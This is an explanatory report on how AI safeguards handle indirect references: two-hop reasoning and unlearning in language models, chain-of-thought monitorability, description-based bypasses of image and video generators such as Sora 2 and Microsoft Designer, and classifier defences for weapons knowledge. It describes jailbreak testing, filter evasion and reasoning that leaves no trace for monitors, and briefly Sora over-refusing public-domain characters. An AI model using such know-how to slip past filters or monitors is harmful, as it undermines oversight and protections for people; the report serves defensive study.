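Shah and colleagues looked for signs that Llama 3.1 8B identifies a described entity only in its later layers. They used PatchScopes, a technique that translates a hidden state into ordinary words, to see which entity the model was representing at each of its 32 layers. They compared a direct question about who wrote *The Shining* with a two-hop version that described the book by its protagonist.

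For the direct question, King appeared in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, because direct questions rely on them, and so leaves the later lookup in a two-hop question intact.

They call this a "candidate explanation", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. They examined the model before unlearning, so the analysis can't show which layers unlearning changed. Layers 12 to 32 make up about two thirds of the model and include much of the middle, so the model may look up King in some of the same layers for both questions. Researchers can also read an entity from a layer that the model doesn't use for its answer. To rule that out, they would have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changed, as Lindsey and colleagues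 did with preeclampsia.

All twelve unlearning methods worked less well with each added hop, including in-context unlearning and ULD, which leave the main model's weights unchanged. Damage to the model's middle layers therefore can't explain the pattern for these two methods, and whatever does explain it may also contribute to the pattern for the other ten.

Asking the models to write out their steps also barely changed their accuracy on the two-hop questions. If late lookup were the whole problem, accuracy should have fallen towards the lower level for direct questions, because a model that has written down "*The Shining*" has only the direct question left to answer. Late lookup is therefore at most part of the explanation, unless the models skipped the steps they were asked to write.

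### New links and old ones

Safety training usually happens during fine-tuning, after a model has acquired most of its knowledge. The model learns from ordinary text that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, and fine-tuning later teaches it to decline to discuss him. A description such as "the man who wrote *The Shining*" can trigger the refusal only if the model connects the description to King and King to the refusal.

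Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied how well models make such connections in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, although they used facts instead of refusals. They invented 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the individual facts. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on two-hop questions, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then asked two-hop questions about the other 243 chains, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

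The models answered well when they wrote out the steps. Otherwise they did no better than chance, even though they recalled the individual facts perfectly. Because the people and cities were invented, the models could not have learned the answers from earlier text.

The order of the layers alone does not seem to explain this. A model can use Hay to look up Showing only if it stores the fact about Russ in an earlier layer than the fact about Hay. But if a model spread its facts evenly over its layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Accuracy should then have been around 50%, and probably higher, because a model may store some facts more than once.

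Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama recall the facts in the right order. They trained the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts, which makes this result a little harder to interpret. They also tried adding a training signal that pushed a layer to represent the bridge entity at the point where the question described it, but this failed too.

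The models did combine new facts without writing out the steps when both facts appeared in the same training document or the same request. They also often succeeded when one fact was new and the other came from their original training. For example, after learning that "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

A refusal about a famous person is closer to this mixed case, because the model has already learned whom the description fits and fine-tuning adds only the refusal. The mixed case gives the entity view some support, since it shows that a link added in fine-tuning can combine with earlier knowledge that the request does not state.

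The safeguard is less likely to work if fine-tuning also taught the model about the target. Suppose a company trains a model on facts about an unreleased product, and separately trains it to decline questions that use the product's name. The link between the description and the name and the link between the name and the refusal are both new, so a description probably wouldn't trigger the refusal. For the same reason, the model would also have trouble connecting the description to other facts about the product, though it might still reveal facts that appeared in the same document as the description.

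### Recognising the target without using it

In the Kevin example, the new fact comes first and the old one second. A refusal needs the opposite order, in which the model uses old knowledge to work out who or what is described and then applies something new. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that what a model has learned to do with the second link is crucial.

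Researchers trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial entities and relations, so it had no earlier knowledge to draw on. The model learned every fact, but only some also appeared in its two-hop training questions. The researchers then tested it on new combinations of facts.

| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
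|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, but later |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model had usually identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so this first step did not explain its failures. To test whether the model represented an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it, the researchers replaced the hidden state for a bridge entity with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this often made the answer wrong. Later, the model increasingly answered correctly with the replacement, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions improved at about the same time. This fits the entity view's claim that different routes to a target can lead to the same representation, though here that happened only after long training.

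The failures came from the upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers can already find the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity instead and have to apply the second fact to it themselves. They could do this only for facts the model had already used as a second step. This account is supported by the fact that a linear formula predicted the final hidden state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

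If refusals work similarly, a model could identify King from a description and still answer. It would have learned to refuse in response to his name, but not in response to the internal representation of him that forms halfway through its layers. Both the wording view and the entity view would then be partly right, because the model would identify the target but the safeguard would depend on the name.

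In the experiment, once the model had learned to use a fact as a second step, it could also use that fact after first facts that had never appeared in two-hop training. By analogy, including a few descriptions of King in the safety training might help the refusal extend to many other descriptions of him. It would not necessarily help with another author who appeared in that training only by name.

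This is a lot to infer from a tiny model. A large language model gets plenty of practice at reasoning from internal representations before anyone trains it to refuse. Thousands of targets also share the same refusal behaviour, whereas each artificial fact had its own answer. In Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude, features for many specific dangers feed into general features for harmful requests, which suggests that the second step may be easier for refusals than for facts.

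Zhang and colleagues largely removed the failures by making the model's top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the same layers processed the question twice. An entity identified in the first pass goes back into these layers, where the model has already learned to look up facts. This looped model did well on all four combinations.

A looped design, which runs the same layers more than once, would weaken the timing argument, because what the model works out late in one pass is available from the start of the next. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. If so, layer analyses of older models such as Llama 3.1 8B may be a poor guide to when Astra recognises a target.

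### How many hops models can manage

Tests from January 2026 give some indication of how far latent reasoning has advanced. Models had to immediately answer questions that chained well-known facts. One question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model has to recall that the atomic number is 37, add it to 1900, and then recall who won in 1937.

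| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

GPT-4's result on three hops is no better than guessing, since always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.

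Padding raised the scores for Gemini and Opus 4. The test added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which contain no useful information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. So whether a model works out who or what is described may depend on how much text follows the description, as well as on the model's knowledge.

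Gemini's figures are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test used a workaround to get an immediate answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Gemini may still have done hidden reasoning in some cases, which would make its score too high, but the unusual format could also have made the score too low.

The choice of facts also affected the results. When questions were limited to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini's lead over Opus 4 is therefore uncertain, but both are far ahead of GPT-4.

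Models have difficulty looking up facts when each lookup depends on the one before. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died in all 128 attempts, but they can look up those two numbers in parallel. They did worse at naming the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which requires finishing the sum before looking up the element. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with padding and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never got it right. Recognising a target from a description and then recalling something about it also requires one lookup after another.

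The test left out descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so commonly used for Andrew Johnson that a model may recognise him at once, making a question about his birthday closer to one hop than two. The scores in the table therefore probably understate how often models resolve familiar descriptions, such as "the author of *The Shining*", and may be a better guide to obscure ones.

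### Why small models fail at simple chains

Results from smaller models look much worse. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each two-hop question came with the birth years of three people and three statements that each linked another person to one of them by a shared birth year. For example, given that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

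Nearly every model stayed within five points of that, except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models), which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researcher put 500 fragments of unrelated text among the statements. Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99.1% at repeating a birth year that the text stated directly, so the extra hop was the problem.

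This task should be easier than working out which famous person a description refers to, because the facts are in the request and the model does not have to recall them. In a similar exercise, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the request contained tables of all the facts and repeated the material. Allen-Zhu's models, by contrast, had been trained only to predict text. This suggests that size and training account for much of the difference, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

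The poor results at 8 billion parameters are hard to reconcile with those of Shah and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B answered nearly all of their two-hop questions correctly before unlearning. Their selection of questions explains part of the difference. The rest may be because the facts they asked about often appear together in text, as *The Shining*, Torrance and King do. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine facts from the same document even when they failed to combine facts from separate ones.

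Balesni and colleagues also cite earlier work by Yang and others, which found that memorised answers account for much, though not all, of models' performance on real-world two-hop questions. If Llama had memorised a direct link between Torrance and King, the question about the book's protagonist would hardly involve a second hop. Unlearning might then miss that link because it is a separate fact, rather than because the model looks up the author in a late layer. The layer analysis is some evidence against this, since *The Shining* did appear in the early layers, but the model may have represented the book without needing it for the answer.

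Unlearning tests that ask about famous people mix descriptions the model has to work out with descriptions it has memorized. A safeguard could fail on a memorized description simply because the safeguard training left it out, just as it might miss an alias. To isolate the effect of when the model identifies the target, researchers would need facts that the model recalls reliably but that rarely or never appeared together in its training data.

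### Reasoning that leaves no name to find

More capable models are likely to work out who or what more descriptions refer to without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model reasons better without written steps when its base model predicts text more accurately (has lower perplexity). Some architectural changes also help. OpenAI, whose main concern was oversight, expects written reasoning to reveal less about models as they become more intelligent.

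The post by draganover similarly argues that better perplexity consistently leads to stronger unwritten reasoning. Allen-Zhu's results suggest that this doesn't hold across different designs. All of the 8-billion-parameter models that used a less compute-intensive alternative to the standard Transformer predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain Transformer did. They still did no better than guessing on the two-hop questions, while the Transformer reached about 50%. Perplexity may be a good guide to unwritten reasoning only within one family of models.

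The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same trend in unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

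One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

A model that can work through a 40-minute mathematics problem internally can probably also link two or three facts it knows well, although a model could be very good at mathematics and only fairly good at recalling who wrote a book. The near-chance results from older and smaller models are therefore a poor guide to what Astra can identify from a description.

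Better latent reasoning could help or harm a safeguard, depending on what triggers the refusal. If the model refuses based on who or what is described, better reasoning should help, because the model would recognise more targets from their descriptions and perhaps recognise them earlier. But it would also let the model answer more indirect questions, including some that older models could not answer. If the refusal depends on the name, the safeguard would not stop the model from answering them.

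Content filters that read the model's written reasoning would be somewhat less useful if the model identified the target internally, because the target's name might never appear in any text the filters can check. A model that works through the birthplace question in writing will probably mention Stephen King, and even a simple word list could catch that.

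## People and fictional characters in image and video generators

An image generator can show a target without anyone naming it. If a user describes the appearance of Nintendo's character Mario, his name may not appear in the request or at any later step, and the resulting picture contains no text. By contrast, a chatbot's answer about Stephen King usually contains his name.

An image generator may not need to identify who is being described. A language model usually has to identify King to give his birthplace, but an image generator only has to draw the features in the request. If those features are Mario's, the result is a picture of Mario. The generator may also add features that the request left out, because many of the training pictures with similar captions may have shown him.

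Users can therefore get a protected character or a real person by accident. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, in a trial, an early version of the image generator, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT, occasionally produced public figures whom the user had not named.

### A test with 50 characters

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, compared names with descriptions for 50 famous characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. For each character, they had GPT-4 write a description of about 60 words without the name. They ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image model, at first without any safeguard.

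The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to check whether each picture contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers judged 200 of the pictures themselves, and GPT-4V's answers matched the majority judgment on 82.5% of them. Agreement fell to 69% when GPT-4V's prompt named the character to look for.

Playground generated about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names and about 48% when prompted with descriptions. If it had blocked every request that contained a name, users could still have obtained almost half of the characters by describing them.

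The gap between names and descriptions is less certain than it appears from these figures. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) tested the same 50 characters with new descriptions of about 50 words. The table gives the average number of characters detected.

| Test | Names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Playground v2.5 | 30 | 24 |
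| Chiba-Okabe and Su, Playground v2.5 | 39 | 13 |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, PixArt-α | 28 | 14 |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, Stable Diffusion XL | 41 | 13 |

On the same model, descriptions worked four fifths as often as names in the first study and one third as often in the second. The second study used new descriptions, which probably explains part of the difference, since results also varied by description within the first study. Both studies show that descriptions can produce protected characters, but neither gives a reliable rate.

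When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, Playground produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and when they replaced three letters, it produced one. This suggests that the name and the description produce the same picture separately, rather than through a shared representation of the character. That fits the wording view better than the entity view, although a misspelled name may simply contain too little information to identify the character.

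The researchers also tested DALL·E 3, which blocked requests that named a character but still produced recognisable characters from some of the descriptions. They give examples but no rate, so this part of the study doesn't show how often descriptions got past the safeguard. OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3.

### Rewriting the request and excluding the character

Before DALL·E 3 drew an image, a language model rewrote the user's request as a longer description without protected names. He et al. imitated this step using GPT-4 and a version of DALL·E's instructions that others had extracted from the system.

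They combined rewriting with exclusions, which are words that tell the generator what to avoid. A generator of this kind starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in steps. At each step it makes one prediction from the request and another from the exclusions, and combines them:

prediction = exclusion + w × (request − exclusion)

When w is above 1 (these tests used 3), the picture moves towards the request and away from the exclusions. The next table shows how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V detected when the user's original request was the character's name.

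| Exclusions | Original request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| The phrase "copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

When rewriting the request was the only safeguard, almost half of the detected characters still appeared, because a rewritten request can still describe a character's features without the name. The rewrites that failed contained more words closely associated with the character than the ones that worked.

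Excluding copyrighted characters in general made no difference to the original requests and did not help with the rewritten ones. The exclusion evidently had to identify the character. Exclusions that did so also worked on requests that never used the name. For the 60-word descriptions, excluding the character by name cut the number of detected characters from 21 to about 10.

With the safeguards on, the user still got roughly the right kind of picture. Another model estimated the probability that each picture showed the character's most general trait, such as being a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse. The estimate was 0.75 without safeguards and 0.81 with the full combination. This test is lenient, because someone who wanted Mickey would probably not be satisfied with just any cartoon mouse.

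The full combination removed 81% to 95% of the detections on four image models, but only 60% on VideoFusion, a video generator. The researchers checked three frames from each video, so the safeguard may have had more chances to fail than it would with a single image.

All of this depends on first identifying the character the user has in mind. He et al. mostly assumed that a system could do this. In a separate test, they asked a language model whether each of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary requests resembled a copyrighted character. It flagged 94% of the descriptions and 3.3% of the ordinary requests. Those rates don't measure whether the model can name the right character, which the exclusions require.

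If one request in 100 described a protected character, even a low false-alarm rate would produce about 329 false flags in 10,000 requests, compared with about 94 correct ones. These false flags matter less than ones that lead to a refusal, because the user still gets a picture, and the generator only steers it away from a character the user didn't want.

This design applies the entity view using two models. A language model works out whom the description fits before the image generator starts, which avoids the problem of recognising the target too late. The design should work better for characters as famous as these 50 than for obscure ones.

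Chiba-Okabe and Su added a safeguard that works on the pictures themselves. Their system rewrites the request in 20 slightly different ways, makes a picture from each, and shows the user only the most typical one. It scores picture i by its average distance d from the others and picks the lowest score:

score(i) = (1 ÷ 19) × Σ d(i, j), summed over the other 19 pictures

Choosing the most typical picture is meant to filter out protected characters, since they are distinctive and pictures of them will usually be outliers. When requests described the character, rewriting and exclusions had already reduced the number of characters detected from about 13 to about 1 on each of three models. Adding this step brought the number to zero on two of them and left the third unchanged, a difference too small to mean much. It helped more when requests named the character, cutting detections on Playground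 from 6.7 to 3.3.

The selection step does not require the character's identity, but the exclusions in the same system do. The step also fails if the generator draws the character most of the time, because the typical picture then shows the character.

### Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members used Designer, Microsoft's image generator. A later 404 Media article, *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*, reported that users had got past Designer's safeguards with indirect references.

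Microsoft first said that it was investigating. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, it then said that it could not reproduce the images and had found "no evidence" that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but that it had strengthened its text filters as a precaution.

Other accounts suggest the opposite. Researchers at Graphika, a social network analysis company, found that 4chan users had spent weeks competing to get round the filters of popular image generators, including Designer, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). GeekWire reported that a Microsoft engineer also wrote to members of Congress that the company had known of weaknesses in DALL·E 3 and in products built on it, such as Designer.

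Microsoft's statement and these accounts may both be accurate. A filter that checks for explicit wording works as designed when it allows a request containing none, and its records would show no bypass. Microsoft's failure to reproduce the images is weak evidence unless its testers knew what the users had typed. Stronger text filters could block the wording Microsoft had learned about, but users could look for new wording.

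### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, on September 30, 2025. At first, users could make videos of copyrighted characters unless the rightsholder opted out. After users made large numbers of these videos, OpenAI reversed the rule and allowed only characters whose rightsholders had opted in.

The new safeguards blocked too much. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that about a week after the launch, Sora refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, both in the public domain, and for a video of Dracula in Paris.

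In 404 Media's tests, Sora refused to make videos of a Nintendo game, an American cartoon and a political streamer when the request named them, but made the videos when the request used indirect references instead. The videos of the game and the cartoon were close copies. The man in the third video had the streamer's glasses and a similar voice and hair, but did not look exactly like him.

These tests suggest that the check on the user's request determined what was blocked, because a check that recognised the cartoon in the finished video would have blocked it however the request was worded. A handful of examples is too few to establish how often the safeguard failed. OpenAI did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

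OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes models that checked finished videos by scanning the frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene. On difficult test requests, these checks stopped 98.4% of sexual content that used a person's likeness and let through 97.6% of the harmless videos. OpenAI gives no figure for copyrighted characters. It published the card on launch day, when the opt-out rule still applied, so the checks may not have screened for most characters.

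For real people, OpenAI relied partly on consent. Users could record their own likeness and decide who could use it, and the company tried to block depictions of public figures who had not recorded theirs. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) describes the same approach, which still included checks of several video frames and the sound. OpenAI shut down Sora on April 26, 2026, so outsiders can no longer test whether the later safeguards closed the gaps.

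### Checks on the finished image

A check on the finished picture does not depend on whether the user typed a name or a description. OpenAI added one for public figures after the DALL·E 3 trial, along with a longer list of blocked names and more refusals. It then tried 500 requests from the trial that were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system blocked 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without a public figure.

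By 2026 this kind of check had become a main safeguard in OpenAI's image generators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a set of classifiers that screens the request before image generation starts. A separate model that can reason about images and OpenAI's policies then checks any pictures the user supplied and, finally, the finished image.

OpenAI tested the system with 3,112 requests written to produce forbidden images. It turned off the blocking to see what the generator would draw, had a grading model judge each image ten times, and counted how many forbidden images each check would have caught. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can search the web before drawing.

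| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one of them | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Caught by the image check after the request check had missed them | 82.7% | 76.0% |

The last row, calculated from OpenAI's counts, is the most relevant to indirect references. In standard mode, the request check missed 156 forbidden images, and the image check caught 129 of them. The image check's success rate on these images was only slightly lower than its overall rate, and almost equal to it in thinking mode. So wording that got past the request check had little effect on the image check.

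It is less clear how well this applies to likeness, because the test covered all of OpenAI's policies, including those on violence and sexual content. To detect a person's likeness, a model has to recognise a particular face, which it doesn't need to do to detect blood.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often requests designed to produce forbidden images led to one that the user would have seen. The overall rate was 1.09% for the Sunburst model and 1.41% for Flare. For the category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, the rates were 1.64% and 1.53%. These figures do not measure likeness alone, because the category also covers religious figures, satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. Copyrighted characters have no category of their own.

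OpenAI has also changed which pictures of people it forbids. In March 2025 it replaced its general block on public figures with an opt-out list. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI explained that this was a way to avoid deciding who is important enough to protect. The programmer Simon Willison described the new policy as much more permissive than the one for DALL·E. An ordinary portrait of a politician who has not opted out therefore no longer counts as a safeguard failure, which makes the 2023 and 2026 figures hard to compare.

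A description could get around an opt-out list that matches names. If the list matches faces instead, the company needs to know what each person on it looks like, which is easy for a film star and much harder for a private person.

Other companies have published less. After Disney sent Google a legal demand in December 2025, Gemini began refusing to draw Disney characters. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* found that Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests, though it still drew Shrek, another studio's character. The refusals of subtle requests suggest that Google's safeguard recognised the characters or checked the pictures, but a few informal tests cannot show which. TechRadar doubted that the block would stop every request.

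ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took a different approach with its video generator Seedance 2.0. When it released the model more widely in March 2026, it barred users from making videos out of pictures or videos that contain real faces, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0*. In February, a realistic fake video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt had drawn complaints from Hollywood studios, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses. ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported.

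That rule protects private people as well as celebrities, because the system only has to detect a real face, not identify it. However, it also prevents users from animating pictures of themselves, and it does not cover people or characters described in words. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) mentions reports that users could still obtain figures resembling protected ones. For the newer Seedance 2.5, CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* lists blocked requests, moderation, technology against unauthorised characters and cooperation with rightsholders. ByteDance does not appear to have published any success rates.

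### Would removing the training data be enough?

404 Media argues that no such safeguard addresses the underlying problem, which is the training data. Sora could produce a Nintendo game only because it was trained on footage of the game, so OpenAI would have to remove the footage and retrain the model. The article adds that OpenAI could not do this, because Sora would not work without copyrighted material.

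The first part of the argument is largely right. A model that had not been trained on a character would have no stored appearance to link to the name, and it would be much less likely to produce the character from a vague request. Content filters leave the model able to produce the character, and privacy campaigners have made the same point about chatbots that block names.

Removal would not be enough either, because a detailed description can supply the features that the model no longer associates with a name, as Bogen and colleagues pointed out about Spiderman. Users can also supply a likeness by uploading a photograph. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that ChatGPT Images 2.5 was much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets recognisable in edited pictures. This does not require training the model on those people or pets, so deleting every picture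 of a private person from the training data would do little to stop someone from uploading another.

It is also difficult to remove all the relevant pictures from training data. OpenAI filtered the most explicit pictures out of DALL·E 3's training data, yet the early model could still produce sexual content. OpenAI had loosened its broadest filters and used narrower ones because the broad ones removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Fictional characters would pose a similar problem, since pictures of Mario, for example, include toys, costumes and fan art as well as official images. Developers have also tried removing training data to keep knowledge of weapons out of language models, where a user cannot use a photograph to identify the target.

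The claim that Sora could not exist without copyrighted material is about all such material together, so it does not show that a video generator needs any particular character. A model trained without one cartoon would probably work about as well. The cost of retraining is a stronger objection to removing characters from the training data, because new removal requests would keep arriving after each training run.

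404 Media acknowledges that checks on finished images are effective, though more expensive than blocking words. OpenAI's 2026 results support this, but they also show that the checks can't guarantee that every forbidden image is blocked. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing a forbidden image, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one.

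## Pathogens and weapons: classifiers and removed knowledge

Developers try to block certain kinds of help, such as the steps for producing a weapon, whatever words a user chooses. A list of names would be a poor safeguard because newspapers, textbooks and vaccine research all name dangerous pathogens, while a set of working instructions may not name one. The two main defences are classifiers, which check requests and answers but leave the knowledge in the model, and methods that remove the knowledge, either from the finished model or from its training data.

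### Rules instead of names

Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers from a set of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. In an example for chemical weapons from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules allow a model to explain high-school chemistry or list common medications, but forbid it to help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

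A language model without safety training uses the rules to write training examples, starting with requests in every category and then adding harmless and harmful answers to them. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known ways of evading safeguards. These changes alter the wording but keep the meaning and the label.

This addresses the problem with training a refusal on 1,000 requests that all contain "Stephen King". If harmful examples come in many wordings, a classifier that reacts to a single word will miss many of them, so training favours a rule based more on meaning. The classifier may still rely on technical vocabulary that the paraphrases share and harmless text rarely contains.

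The first system had two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each word fragment, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for an approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours testing it, but nobody obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, for chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of evasion attempts that the researchers had kept out of its training, while the model without classifiers refused 14% of them. The later version raised refusals on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage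 points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Written rules are also easier to revise than a trained refusal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that passed almost every biology question to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it then rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with both harmless and harmful uses, but does not report what share it catches.

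A block on nearly all biology hardly depends on names, because the classifier only has to recognise the subject. OpenAI has used a similar idea as a first step, with a fast classifier that sends any text about biology for closer checking.

### Reading the answer with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that indirect or divided references weakened the first system, which checked requests and answers separately. For example, a filter given only the answer "He was born in Portland, Maine" cannot identify the person, but it has enough information to identify Stephen King if it is also given the question about the author of *The Shining*.

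The remedy, published in January 2026, was a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. It first judges the request alone, then repeatedly judges the whole exchange as the answer grows. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing request classifier also worked well on complete exchanges. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model had to read the answers.

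People tested the old and new designs by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A high-risk failure was any approach that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table includes two later designs, which add a first stage that uses less compute.

| System | Test queries | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Real traffic flagged |
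|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half the failure rate of the old design, but its two failures are too few to establish a difference. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of their 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the old system, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

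Even that calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, but a tester who finds a weakness will keep using it. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the old and new designs protected different models.

The time testers needed supports the same conclusion. They found four ways to get the old system to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. By their own reports, these took an average of 27 hours' work. They found only one way to do this with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

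Evading the old system also made the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49% with one approach and to 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find approaches that reduce the model's usefulness less.

### Probes on the model's activations

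Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. The two-stage design screens everything with a smaller classifier and sends only the suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself. Together with other savings, this design cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

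No tester in Anthropic's reward programme found a single approach that got this system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme, using considerable effort and automated tools, did find approaches that worked across the questions. Whether a test finds such an approach therefore depends heavily on who is searching and what tools they use.

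The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe on the guarded model itself. The model has already computed its hidden states in order to write the answer, so the probe only has to weigh them up. If h is the list of numbers from all the layers at one word fragment, the probe calculates

z = w · h + b

and turns the score z into a probability of harm. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. On an open model with 46 layers, this takes about 377,000 operations per fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

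One difficulty in training is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. An ordinary training method would push the probe towards a 50% probability throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead weight the error at each position t in proportion to

exp(z(t) ÷ τ)

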